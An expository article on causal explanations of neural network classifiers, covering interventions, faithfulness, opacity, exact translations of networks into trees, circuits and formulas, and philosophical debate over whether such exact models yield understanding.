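# Causal models as explanations of neural network classifiers: faithfulness, opacity and high-dimensional inputs

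## What is a causal explanation of a neural network classifier?

A causal explanation of a neural network classifier explains what causes the classifier to give an input a particular label. It identifies variables, which may be parts of the input or quantities inside the network, and describes how the label would change if they had other values. Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use classifiers, but the people who build them often cannot explain why a particular applicant or scan received its label. Causal explanations are one of several attempts to explain such labels.

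A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, trained a small one at the Alan Turing Institute. It takes an image of a handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels, as a list of 784 numbers, and returns a label from 0 to 9. Between input and output sit two hidden layers of 32 units each. A unit, or neuron, multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's activation. In symbols,

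$$h_1 = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \qquad y = W_3 h_2 + b_3,$$

where $x$ is the image, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations of the hidden layers, and $y$ is a list of ten scores. The label is the digit with the highest score.

The network has 26,506 weights and biases. A training algorithm sets them by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on 60,000 labelled images. After training they stay fixed, while the activations change with every image. The trained network correctly labels 96.7% of 10,000 test images.

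### The network as a causal model

A causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each, a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind study of language models, gives the usual formal version, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A model is a tuple $\langle U, V, F, P(u)\rangle$. The variables in $U$ are exogenous, which means their values come from outside the model. The variables in $V$ are endogenous, and $F$ contains a function for each that computes its value from its "parents", the variables it directly depends on. $P(u)$ gives the probabilities of the exogenous values. The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each parent to each of its children.

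An intervention, written $do(Z = z')$ in Pearl's notation, sets a variable $Z$ to a chosen value $z'$. It replaces the function for $Z$ with a constant, which removes the arrows into $Z$ but keeps the arrows out of it, so the rest of the model can still respond. Observing that a hidden unit is at zero provides evidence about the image that produced that value, whereas setting the unit to zero provides no evidence about anything upstream.

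A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if some variable had taken another value. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes the standard three-step method for working one out. Abduction infers the outside conditions from what actually happened, action changes the chosen variable, and prediction runs the altered model forward under the same conditions.

A trained network already fits this definition. The pixels are the exogenous variables, the activations and scores are the endogenous ones, and the weights and biases determine the functions. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes such a network as $H_1 = f_1(X)$, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$, $Y = f_3(H_2)$, and notes that the model is deterministic because the input and the intervention determine everything else. By 2025 this view was widely accepted, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*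 (2025) introduces it as "a standard framing".

Suppose the digit network labels an image 4, with a score of 6.0 for 4 and 5.2 for 9. The seventh unit of the second hidden layer has activation 2.0 on this image, and its weights to the two scores are 0.9 and 0.3. Setting the unit to zero lowers the score for 4 by 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8, to 4.2, and the score for 9 by 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6, to 4.6, so the label becomes 9. The pixels and the first hidden layer keep their values because they are upstream of the unit. The experiment also establishes the counterfactual that the network would have labelled this image 9 if the unit had been at zero. Abduction, which can be the hard part in medicine or history, takes no work here because the outside conditions are just the image, which the experimenter already has.

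A neural network's causal model is known from the start, whereas in most sciences the causal model is a hypothesis that researchers test by intervening. This seems to be an advantage for causal explanation, but it also means that finding causes inside a network can be uninformative. *The Tangled Web They Weave* points out that intervening on neurons one at a time, and recording which later neurons respond, only reproduces the network's architecture.

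James Woodward's philosophical account of causation leads to the same conclusion. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* summarises it as follows. One variable is a direct cause of another if some possible intervention on the first changes the second while everything else is held fixed. By that test, any pixel with a nonzero weight to a first-layer unit is a direct cause of that unit's activation. If no weight is exactly zero, the digit network has 25,088 such causal relations between the pixels and the first layer. All of them are real, but listing them would not explain why the network classified the image as a 4.

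### The network, the world and the applicant

McGrath and colleagues note that treating a network as a causal model does not imply that the network has learned the causal structure behind its training data. In the digit example, the causal arrows point in opposite directions, because the digit a writer has in mind causes the marks on the paper, while in the network the pixels cause the label.

*Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes causal relationships in the world from those inside a deep model and says the two are very likely to differ. Comparing them can reveal bias. In the taxonomy's example, gender causes lower wages in a biased model, and comparison with the causes in the world would expose that link as a bias. This comparison requires a causal model of the world as well as one of the network, and a correct causal model of the network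 does not tell us which causal relationships hold in the world.

Someone whom a classifier has turned down for a loan may want to know what to do about it. Researchers call such advice algorithmic recourse. According to *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022), the advice has to be causal because it is meant to guide action. That action takes place in the applicant's life, not in the classifier. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) points out that an action is an intervention in the world with downstream effects. For example, a person who moves somewhere cheaper to cut expenses may also lose income, and both numbers go into the next application.

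Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, express this in a small formal model. An action $a$ changes the applicant's features by $\Delta x = G_x^\top a$ and the true outcome, such as repayment, by $\Delta y = G_y^\top a$, where the matrices $G_x$ and $G_y$ contain all the direct and indirect effects. If the lender scores applicants using a linear rule with weights $w$, the score changes by $w^\top \Delta x$. Their example of gaming is an applicant who opens dummy credit card accounts. In the model, this makes $w^\top \Delta x$ positive but leaves $\Delta y$ at zero. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, make the same distinction between actions that lead to acceptance and actions that lead to improvement.

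The dummy accounts show that a causal claim about one of the three subjects may not hold for the others. Having more accounts causes the classifier to give a higher score, but it does not cause people to repay. Advice to open another account works for the applicant until the lender retrains the model.

Here, the thing being explained is the trained network, as is normal in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems comprehensible. In the glossary of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), "explanation" refers to how a model works, not how the world works. They think the field has misused the word, but applying it to the model has an advantage. Researchers can easily carry out any intervention on a network that they can describe, so they cannot excuse a wrong causal claim in the usual ways, by citing unmeasured variables or experiments that nobody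 can run.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a network can convince people and still be wrong about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, two terms they took from earlier work. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. To show the danger of confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction, which may well be worse than having no explanation.

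An explanation can help people without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a made-up system that marks words in a text as important to a classifier's decision. The system marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the explanations that mark content words and distrust those that mark punctuation, so they make better decisions, even though the marks have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no role in measuring faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

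Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will depart from what the model does on some inputs. Critics can always find such an input, so every method fails a yes-or-no standard. They instead ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or in a given region of the input space. This seems right for explanations that simplify, but it does not apply to the equations of the digit network with all 26,506 numbers filled in, because they leave nothing out.

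Afroogh and colleagues would reply that a black box with a completely faithful explanation is no longer a black box. That holds only if people can follow the explanation. A network is a perfectly faithful model of itself, but a second copy of it doesn't help anyone understand it. The difficulty is to find a simpler model that is still faithful. Causal abstraction, a relation between a network and a simpler causal model under matching interventions, attempts to define exactly what that requires.

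### Opacity

The second copy does not remove opacity. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the modern definition of opacity for computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. Opacity in this sense is relative to the knower, so a process that is essentially opaque to humans might be transparent to another kind of knower.

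In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) points out that the problem with the definition of opacity is the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". If a computation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist can know them all, so it is not opaque, but if the steps are single additions and multiplications, it is doubtful that all of them are relevant. Durán and Formanek, whose proposal Beisbart discusses, avoid this problem by calling a process opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand.

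The digit network is a difficult case for that proposal. Labelling one image takes 26,432 multiplications, which a person could do in about 73 hours at ten seconds each. They would then have confirmed that the network outputs a 4, but would have no better idea why. Beisbart's own definition handles this case better, since it makes a method opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. However, the definition then depends on what understanding is, which philosophers dispute.

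"Why" can also ask about a trained network's outputs or about its training. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque, a term from Søgaard, when they cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) extend the second idea to the whole course of training and trace the opacity to the starting weights, feedback in the algorithm and sensitivity to the data. A causal explanation of a finished classifier addresses inference-opacity. Someone could in principle explain how the digit network tells a 4 from a 9 without knowing how it learned to.

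Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that researchers cannot say how a trained image classifier tells a cat from a dog, even though they understand the short program that trains it, have all its weights and can compute any of its activations. They suggested that explaining this would require an intermediate language in which people could write a powerful image classifier directly, without training.

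Part of that has since happened for a different kind of network. Goworek and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra set only 4% of the weights and left the rest at zero. Two language models then translated the weights back into ordinary code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Access to the weights was enough in this case because they had encoded a program from the start. The networks Astra wrote for the digit task averaged 49.6% accuracy, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82.0%.

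Someone can also have every weight of a trained image classifier and still not understand it. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, every weight of several small image classifiers as text, without class names or any way to run the networks. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, Claude found a pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, Claude still found the two groups, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong, apparently because it relied on the usual order of the labels. It also mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. Most of these results come from single runs, and a human expert could at least have run the networks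 and intervened on them. But Lillicrap and Kording were also considering people who could do this when they wrote that nobody they knew could say how such a network works.

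## How hard is it to build a causal model that matches a network exactly?

It is easy to build a causal model with exactly the same outputs as a network if the model can be any size and doesn't have to simplify the network much. Two models are input-output equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. Some models are equivalent to the network by construction. Others are translations of the network into a tree, a circuit or a set of formulas, which can make certain questions about the network easier to answer.

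### Models that match by construction

A trained network is already a causal model, so it trivially matches itself. The next simplest model has only a variable for each pixel and one for the label, with an arrow from every pixel to the label. Its rule for the label is the network's whole function. For the digit network, this removes the 64 hidden units from the graph and moves their computation into that rule.

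In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use a model of this shape for each image they explain. A pixel variable is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a fixed masking value replaces it. The output variable is 1 if the network gives the masked image the same label as the original. They chose two layers because their tool is meant for networks whose interior the user cannot see. They draw no arrows between pixels, arguing that covering one part of a photograph doesn't change the other pixels.

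A lookup table keeps the same graph but replaces the rule with a list that has one row for every possible image. In principle, anyone could fill it in by running the network on each image. For black and white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the table would need $2^{784}$ rows, or about $10^{236}$. With the usual 256 shades of grey, it would need about $10^{1888}$, while the digit network is specified by 26,506 numbers. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so nobody will ever write the table down. Shrinking the images doesn't help much. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) used digits reduced to 10 by 10 pixels, and a table for images of that size would need about $10^{30}$ rows even in black and white.

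### Networks as decision trees

Networks whose activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, can be rewritten in a less trivial way. A unit is active on an input if its output is positive, and the input's activation pattern records which units are active. For a fixed pattern, active units pass on their sums unchanged and inactive units output zero, so the network reduces to a linear function of the input. Inputs with the same pattern form a region on which the network computes the same linear function.

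Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden layers of three units. It has no biases:

$$a = \sigma(x),\quad b = \sigma(y),\quad c = \sigma(-y), \qquad f = \sigma(-a + b - c) - \sigma(b) + \sigma(c).$$

For $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, both layers give 1, 2 and 0, and the output is $1 - 2 + 0 = -1$. The first two units of each layer are active. The same pattern occurs wherever $x > 0$ and $y > x$, and the output there is $-x$. Six units could in principle form 64 patterns of activity, but only seven occur in this network. Some of these patterns share a linear function, so the output has three distinct linear pieces, $0$, $-x$ and $-y$.

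Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, uses activation patterns to turn a network into a tree. The first node tests whether the first hidden unit is active, which depends on whether a weighted sum of the pixels, plus a bias, is positive. The next level tests the second unit, and so on through the first layer. By the time the tree reaches the second layer, the earlier tests have settled which first-layer units are active. If $A_1$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one, the sums in the second layer of the digit network are

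$$W_2 A_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

which is again a linear function of the pixels. Every test in the tree is therefore a single linear inequality on the input, and every leaf contains the linear function that produces the scores.

The tree has one level per hidden unit, so $d$ units give up to $2^d$ leaves. If the digit network uses ReLU, its tree has 64 levels and up to $2^{64}$ (about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$) leaves, each with 7,850 numbers. Aytekin mentions $2^{64}$ as already intractable. The construction also needs piecewise linear activation functions, because a smooth function such as tanh produces infinitely many branches.

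Many branches have contradictory conditions that no input can satisfy, so removing them doesn't change the tree's output. Aytekin trained a small network to compute $y = x^2$, and removing these branches cut its tree from 16 leaves to 5. In that tree, testing whether $x$ is below 0.32 is pointless once an earlier test has found it below −1.16. The remaining tree is easy to read. It approximates the parabola with five straight lines that meet at $x$ = −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, and Aytekin could see from these numbers that the network had not learned the parabola's symmetry.

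It is hard to know in advance how far a larger tree will shrink when all its contradictory branches are removed. The remaining tree has one leaf for each activation pattern that occurs. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting these patterns is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Jaakkola and Lee showed in *Locally Constant Networks* that $M$ units are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves. The tree can be this much larger than the network because it represents separately what the network stores in shared weights.

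In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) avoid most of the blow-up in tree size by building only the branches that the data reach. On small tables of data, their method's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5, while an earlier exact method's grew as the power 19. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. The weights in each leaf directly give the exact change in each score per unit of each input feature, for every input that reaches that leaf.

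### Networks as circuits and formulas

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, studied networks whose inputs are zeros and ones and whose units output 1 if their sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Each unit is then a logical function. One of their examples outputs 1 when

$$1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \ge 0.52.$$

Trying all eight combinations shows that at least one of $A$ and $B$ must be 1 if $C$ is 0, and both must be 1 if $C$ is 1. Shi and colleagues rewrote every unit this way, connected the results as in the network, and compiled them into a sentential decision diagram, a logical circuit built under restrictions that make certain questions fast to answer. Such a circuit can be much smaller than a tree because branches that continue in the same way can share their continuation.

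They tried this on black-and-white images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. A lookup table for such images would need $2^{256}$ rows, about $10^{77}$. They converted a network that distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy into a circuit of 5,900 nodes, and two networks that distinguished 1 from 2 into circuits of 1,298 and 203 nodes.

With the circuit, a computer can quickly count how many of all possible images receive each label, work out how often a given pixel is white among the images labelled 1, and check whether switching a pixel on can ever change the label, and in which direction. Shi and colleagues used the circuit to find a block of pixels near the middle of the image that had no effect on the output. They also looked for the smallest set of pixels that guarantees a label whatever the rest of the image contains. For one image of a 0, three white pixels were enough. When they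 filled in the other pixels to look like a 1, the network still labelled the image 0. Shi and colleagues call such sets PI-explanations, and *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) lists two later names, sufficient reasons and abductive explanations.

Compilation can run out of memory. In a test on a single unit with 256 inputs, all ten attempts failed this way when the weights had five digits of precision. With weights rounded to two digits, the unit still reached 98.6% accuracy, but the circuit matches the rounded unit rather than the original.

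Preto and Finger (2026), in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, translate ReLU networks with inputs between 0 and 1 and an output clipped to the same range into Łukasiewicz logic formulas of polynomial size. Two earlier methods could produce exponentially large formulas, while this one translates each unit separately and links the results. In Łukasiewicz logic, truth values run from 0 to 1, "not $a$" has the value $1 - a$, and a form of "or", written $a \oplus b$, has the value $\min(1, a + b)$. To express a third of $X$, for example, they introduce a variable $Z$ and require that $Z \oplus Z \oplus Z$ equal $X$ and that $Z$ be at most 1/3. Without the second condition, $Z$ could be anything from 1/3 to 1 when $X$ is 1. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) gives translations into related logics.

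A computer can build Preto and Finger's small formulas quickly, so they cannot make an intractable question about networks tractable. If they did, building the formulas and then answering the question from them would be a fast way to answer it for the network, so the question would not be intractable. The circuits of Shi and colleagues do make hard questions easy, but compiling a network into such a circuit is hard.

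An explicit causal model can also be much larger than the function it represents. *Eventizing Traditionally Opaque Binary Neural Networks as 1-safe Petri net Models* (Tarraf, Chan and colleagues, 2026) models a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as events happen. The network was trained to detect whether exactly one of its inputs is 1, a function that fits in a four-row lookup table. The Petri net has 92,211 elements, mostly because it also represents the arithmetic of training. Tarraf and colleagues estimate that Petri nets of networks for handwritten digits would need 2.3 to 5.4 billion elements. Their model passed its formal checks, such as never getting stuck, but its errors diverged from those of the reference network from about the third pass through the training data. They traced the discrepancy to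 the way the model updates weights.

### Exact on which inputs?

The weakest kind of match is on a test set. A table with 10,000 rows matches the digit network on its 10,000 test images but has no output for any other image. The code translated from the Breakout network's weights also matches its network on a tested set, but it gives outputs for other inputs too.

Two models match on the data distribution if they agree on new inputs from the same source with probability 1 or close to it. A test set can provide evidence of such a match if its images weren't used to build either model. If the models disagreed on a share $p$ of images, they would agree on all 10,000 independently drawn test images with probability $(1 - p)^{10{,}000}$, which is below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.03%. The test set can't provide this evidence for the table of test images, because the table was built from those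 images.

To match a network on the whole input space, a causal model must agree with it on all $10^{236}$ black-and-white images, nearly all of which look like static. Agreement on digits is almost no evidence of agreement on those images. Shi and colleagues' two networks for telling 1 from 2 had test accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%, so they disagreed on at most 4.9% of the test images. But averaged over all $2^{256}$ inputs, 11.77 pixels must change to alter the first network's label and only 3.62 to alter the second's. On the test images the averages are 4.47 and 2.61, which probably matter more to someone who only submits digits.

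Aytekin's full tree and Preto and Finger's formulas match their networks on every permitted input. Monke and colleagues' trees match their networks on the training and test data, up to rounding, but a new input may have an activation pattern for which the tree has no branch. This limits what the trees can show about causes, because interventions on an input often produce inputs unlike any in the data. Monke and colleagues used three common methods to score feature importance in both the networks and their trees. The scores for a network and its tree differed by more than 200% on several classification tasks, and Monke and colleagues concluded that the methods depend on how a model is implemented. But these methods alter inputs, and some of the difference could arise because the tree may not be equivalent to the network on the altered inputs.

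### The same answers by different steps

Two models can agree on every possible input and still compute their answers differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses the task of deciding whether a list of $n$ numbers, each from 1 to $n$, contains every number exactly once. One model sorts the list and checks whether the result is 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another counts how often each number occurs and answers no if any number occurs more than once. For $n = 3$, the two models agree on all 27 possible lists.

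Intervening on the two models' internal variables shows how they differ. Given the list 1, 2, 2, both models answer no. The first has the sorted list 1, 2, 2, and setting its last place to 3 changes the answer to yes. The second has counts of one 1, two 2s and no 3s. Setting the count of 3s to one also supplies the missing 3, but the answer stays no because there are still two 2s.

Sun and Toneva wrote six such algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They then made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate on lists of ten, so the variants are nearly, but not exactly, equivalent. Their similarity measure, which compares the networks' internal activations, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

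## Does an exact match give understanding?

An exact match does not by itself help people understand a classifier. Philosophers who write about machine learning mostly accept this, but they disagree about what is missing and about whether an exact model that nobody understands is still an explanation.

We can apply their views to two exact models of Shi and colleagues' network, which tells a handwritten 0 from a 1. One is a lookup table with a row for each of the $2^{256}$ possible images, which we suppose a computer could store and search instantly. The other is the logical circuit of 5,900 nodes that Shi and colleagues compiled from the network. Both give the network's label for every possible image.

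Some points are easier to see on a single unit. The one that outputs 1 when $1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \ge 0.52$ has a table of eight rows:

| $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

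Someone who studies the rows may notice that the output is 1 exactly when at least two of the conditions $A = 1$, $B = 1$ and $C = 0$ hold. This rule is logically equivalent to the table but much easier to remember and apply.

### Does complexity ever stop an explanation from being one?

In *What is Interpretability?* (2021), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued that making an explanation more complex never stops it from being an explanation. They call this the indefeasibility thesis and apply it to four philosophical accounts of explanation. In Carl Hempel's account, someone explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. For a neural network, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher treat the weights, the connections and the rule for choosing a label as the laws, and the pixel values as the facts. Suppose that a law and some facts about an image entail that the network labels the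 image 0. If we replace that law with a hundred more detailed laws that jointly entail it, the explanation is harder to understand, but the label still follows. They conclude that the longer list is still an explanation, though they don't claim that it is a good one.

By this standard both exact models explain every label, since the label follows from the image together with either the table or the circuit.

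Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown. If an explanation is a true description that someone can give, Páez thinks the thesis is false, because nobody can give one for a deep network. He argues that people cannot relate the weights to features of the input, and that they cannot check which weights the network uses, since many settings would fit the training data equally well.

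The argument about checking seems wrong for the networks discussed here. Anyone with the file can read the weights, even though the training data may not determine them. Shi and colleagues compiled their circuit from known weights, and it correctly describes which label the network gives to every image. Relating weights to features is still hard, but that is a difficulty in understanding a true description, and Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher already allow for it.

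Páez's stronger point relies on Hempel's condition for laws, which, read strictly, cannot explain why the circuit seems more informative than the lookup table. Hempel denied that a statement is a law if it is equivalent to a finite list of particular facts, and Páez says that a description of a trained network is such a list. The lookup table is an even clearer case. But there are only finitely many possible images, so any exact description of how the network labels them, including the circuit, is logically equivalent to the table and fails the condition too.

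Páez also quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, which would then be unnecessary. The circuit is a counterexample, at least if faithfulness means giving the same outputs. It always gives the same label as the network, but it is a different object, and a computer can use it to answer questions that are hard to answer from the network's weights.

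### Understanding as successful use

Páez would rather stop trying to define explanation and ask instead whether people understand the system. They show that they do by using it successfully. He builds on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who equate understanding something with being able to tell what would happen if it were different. Someone who understands a classifier might also be able to repair it, improve it or trick it. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and researchers can test for it.

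A person with the instant lookup table could say what label any altered image would get. If understanding required only correct answers, this person would understand the classifier perfectly, and so would anyone who can run the network on the altered image. Yet people can already run the networks they call opaque. Ylikoski holds that the ability can rest on anything as long as the performance is correct, so he can't easily exclude the person with the table. Páez can do so more easily because he also requires people to identify a system's parts and how they depend on one another. The table's only parts are its rows, which are independent of each other.

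The circuit does better. By having a computer query it, people can find out which pixels never affect the label and which images would fool the network. They need this information to repair a network or trick it. But reading the circuit's 5,900 nodes one by one probably wouldn't teach anyone much.

### What-if questions and generalisations

In James Woodward's interventionist account, an explanation must let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For the single unit, the table gives an output of 1 when only $A$ is 1, and changing $C$ to 1 as well would make it 0. With the full table, we can answer every such question about every image. If an explanation only had to let us answer what-if questions about the input, nothing could be better than the full table.

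In a 2022 passage that Páez quotes, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman writes that a counterfactual helps only when it suggests "a reasonable generalization", and that going case by case does not truly explain how an algorithm works. On this view, an explanation has to link a range of causes to their effects. The table doesn't do this because it contains only individual cases.

A computer can extract generalisations from the circuit. For example, Shi and colleagues found three pixels in an image of a 0 that guarantee the label 0 whenever they are white. The other 253 pixels can vary freely, so this generalisation covers $2^{253}$ images, an eighth of the table. It links a cause to an effect, because turning those three pixels white makes the label 0. It also accounts for the label 0 on the image that Shi and colleagues made to look like a 1.

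However, the generalisation also holds for the table. A reader with unlimited time could collect the $2^{253}$ rows and see that they all have the same label. The circuit contains no more information about the labels than the table, but it gives people a practical way to find the generalisations. Buijsman's condition therefore seems to concern the form of an explanation and the abilities of the person using it. This fits Humphreys's view that opacity is relative to the knower.

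### Measuring what the table lacks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, try to state such conditions mathematically. They collect "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from the philosophy of science and define a score for most of them. Some of these scores are the same for the table and the circuit. Accuracy, for example, is the probability of the observed data given the explanation. Given the images, both models assign probability 1 to every observed label, so both are perfectly accurate.

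The score they call co-explanation is more surprising. They intend it to capture how well an explanation $E$ accounts for several observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together, beyond how well it accounts for each alone:

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

For both models, every probability in this formula is 1, so the score is $\log 1 = 0$, as it is for any exact deterministic model. Yet the circuit seems to be better than the table at accounting for many observations together.

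The circuit is simpler than the table, but only on some measures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can generate it. At one bit per image, the table is $2^{256}$ bits long, while the circuit fits in a small file. But a short program could generate the table by running the network on every image, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is hardly greater than the network's, even though nobody could read the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field still has to find the right measure of simplicity. If the aim is human understanding, this example counts against Kolmogorov complexity.

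They also value explanations that are hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of $\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$, where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is its accuracy and $k$ its complexity, so that small edits don't improve it. The table is easy to vary in the intuitive sense. If an observation contradicts a row, someone can correct that row without changing the others. Changing a row for an image that nobody has tested affects neither the accuracy on the observed data nor the length in bits, so the true table and countless false ones get the same score. Changing a node of the circuit can alter the labels of many images at once, so the change is more likely to conflict with the data.

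Ayonrinde and Jaburi find one existing method, compact proofs, especially promising. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy, then judge the explanation by how high the bound is and how little computation the proof takes. The brute-force proof, which runs the network on every input, gives the best possible bound but takes an enormous amount of computation. In effect, it fills in the lookup table. Gross and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations more faithful to a network's mechanism led to tighter bounds and shorter proofs. By this standard, an explanation can be better than a table that is already exact. As of 2025, however, nobody knew how to get informative bounds this way for much larger networks.

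### The inside of the network

The comparison so far covers only inputs and labels. Many researchers would say that neither model explains the network, because both leave out how it computes its answers. The field of mechanistic interpretability looks for causal mechanisms inside networks, and according to *Mechanistic?* (2024), its narrow definition excludes work that only tests inputs and outputs.

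In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi give four criteria for a valid explanation in this field. It must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself and not a larger software system built around it. It must also be ontic (it refers to real entities), falsifiable (it makes testable predictions) and causal-mechanistic (it gives an unbroken chain of steps from input to output). The lookup table is model-level, and a wrong row would falsify it, but it is not causal-mechanistic because it goes from image to label in one step.

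The circuit's many intermediate steps may not be the steps the network takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate values in the explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer. Shi and colleagues first rewrote each unit as a logical function, and at that stage every intermediate value matched a unit's output exactly. They then compiled these functions into a circuit whose nodes need not correspond to any units. Compilation made the model more useful for answering questions about labels but less so for questions about the network's interior.

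Matching a network's interior is not enough for understanding either, because a copy of the network matches it perfectly and is just as hard to understand. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and co-authors, points out that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables with perfect precision, which they cannot do with brains or economies. The paper concedes that the low-level causal facts about a network are therefore already known, and that knowing them does not make the network understandable to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who knows every particle in the universe and can move each atom at will, but might still be unable to explain the weather.

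Philosophers called mechanists think that understanding a system requires knowing its functional organisation. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by finding the parts that do particular jobs and working out how they interact. The parts need not be single neurons, and the network's designers may not have planned them.

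Their main example comes from Chris Olah and colleagues, who studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and published their results in the online journal *Distill* in 2020 and 2021. They found a group of neurons across five early layers, with about 50,000 weights and biases, that detects curves. They also call this a circuit, but they mean a part of the network, not a logical translation of it. They generated images that strongly activate each neuron, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. To check whether the neurons recognised only a few particular curved objects, they used artificial images, and the neurons responded to curves of any colour, filled or unfilled. The mechanism they described begins with filters for small striped patches. Later neurons combine these into short lines, then longer lines and rough curves, and finally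 curves.

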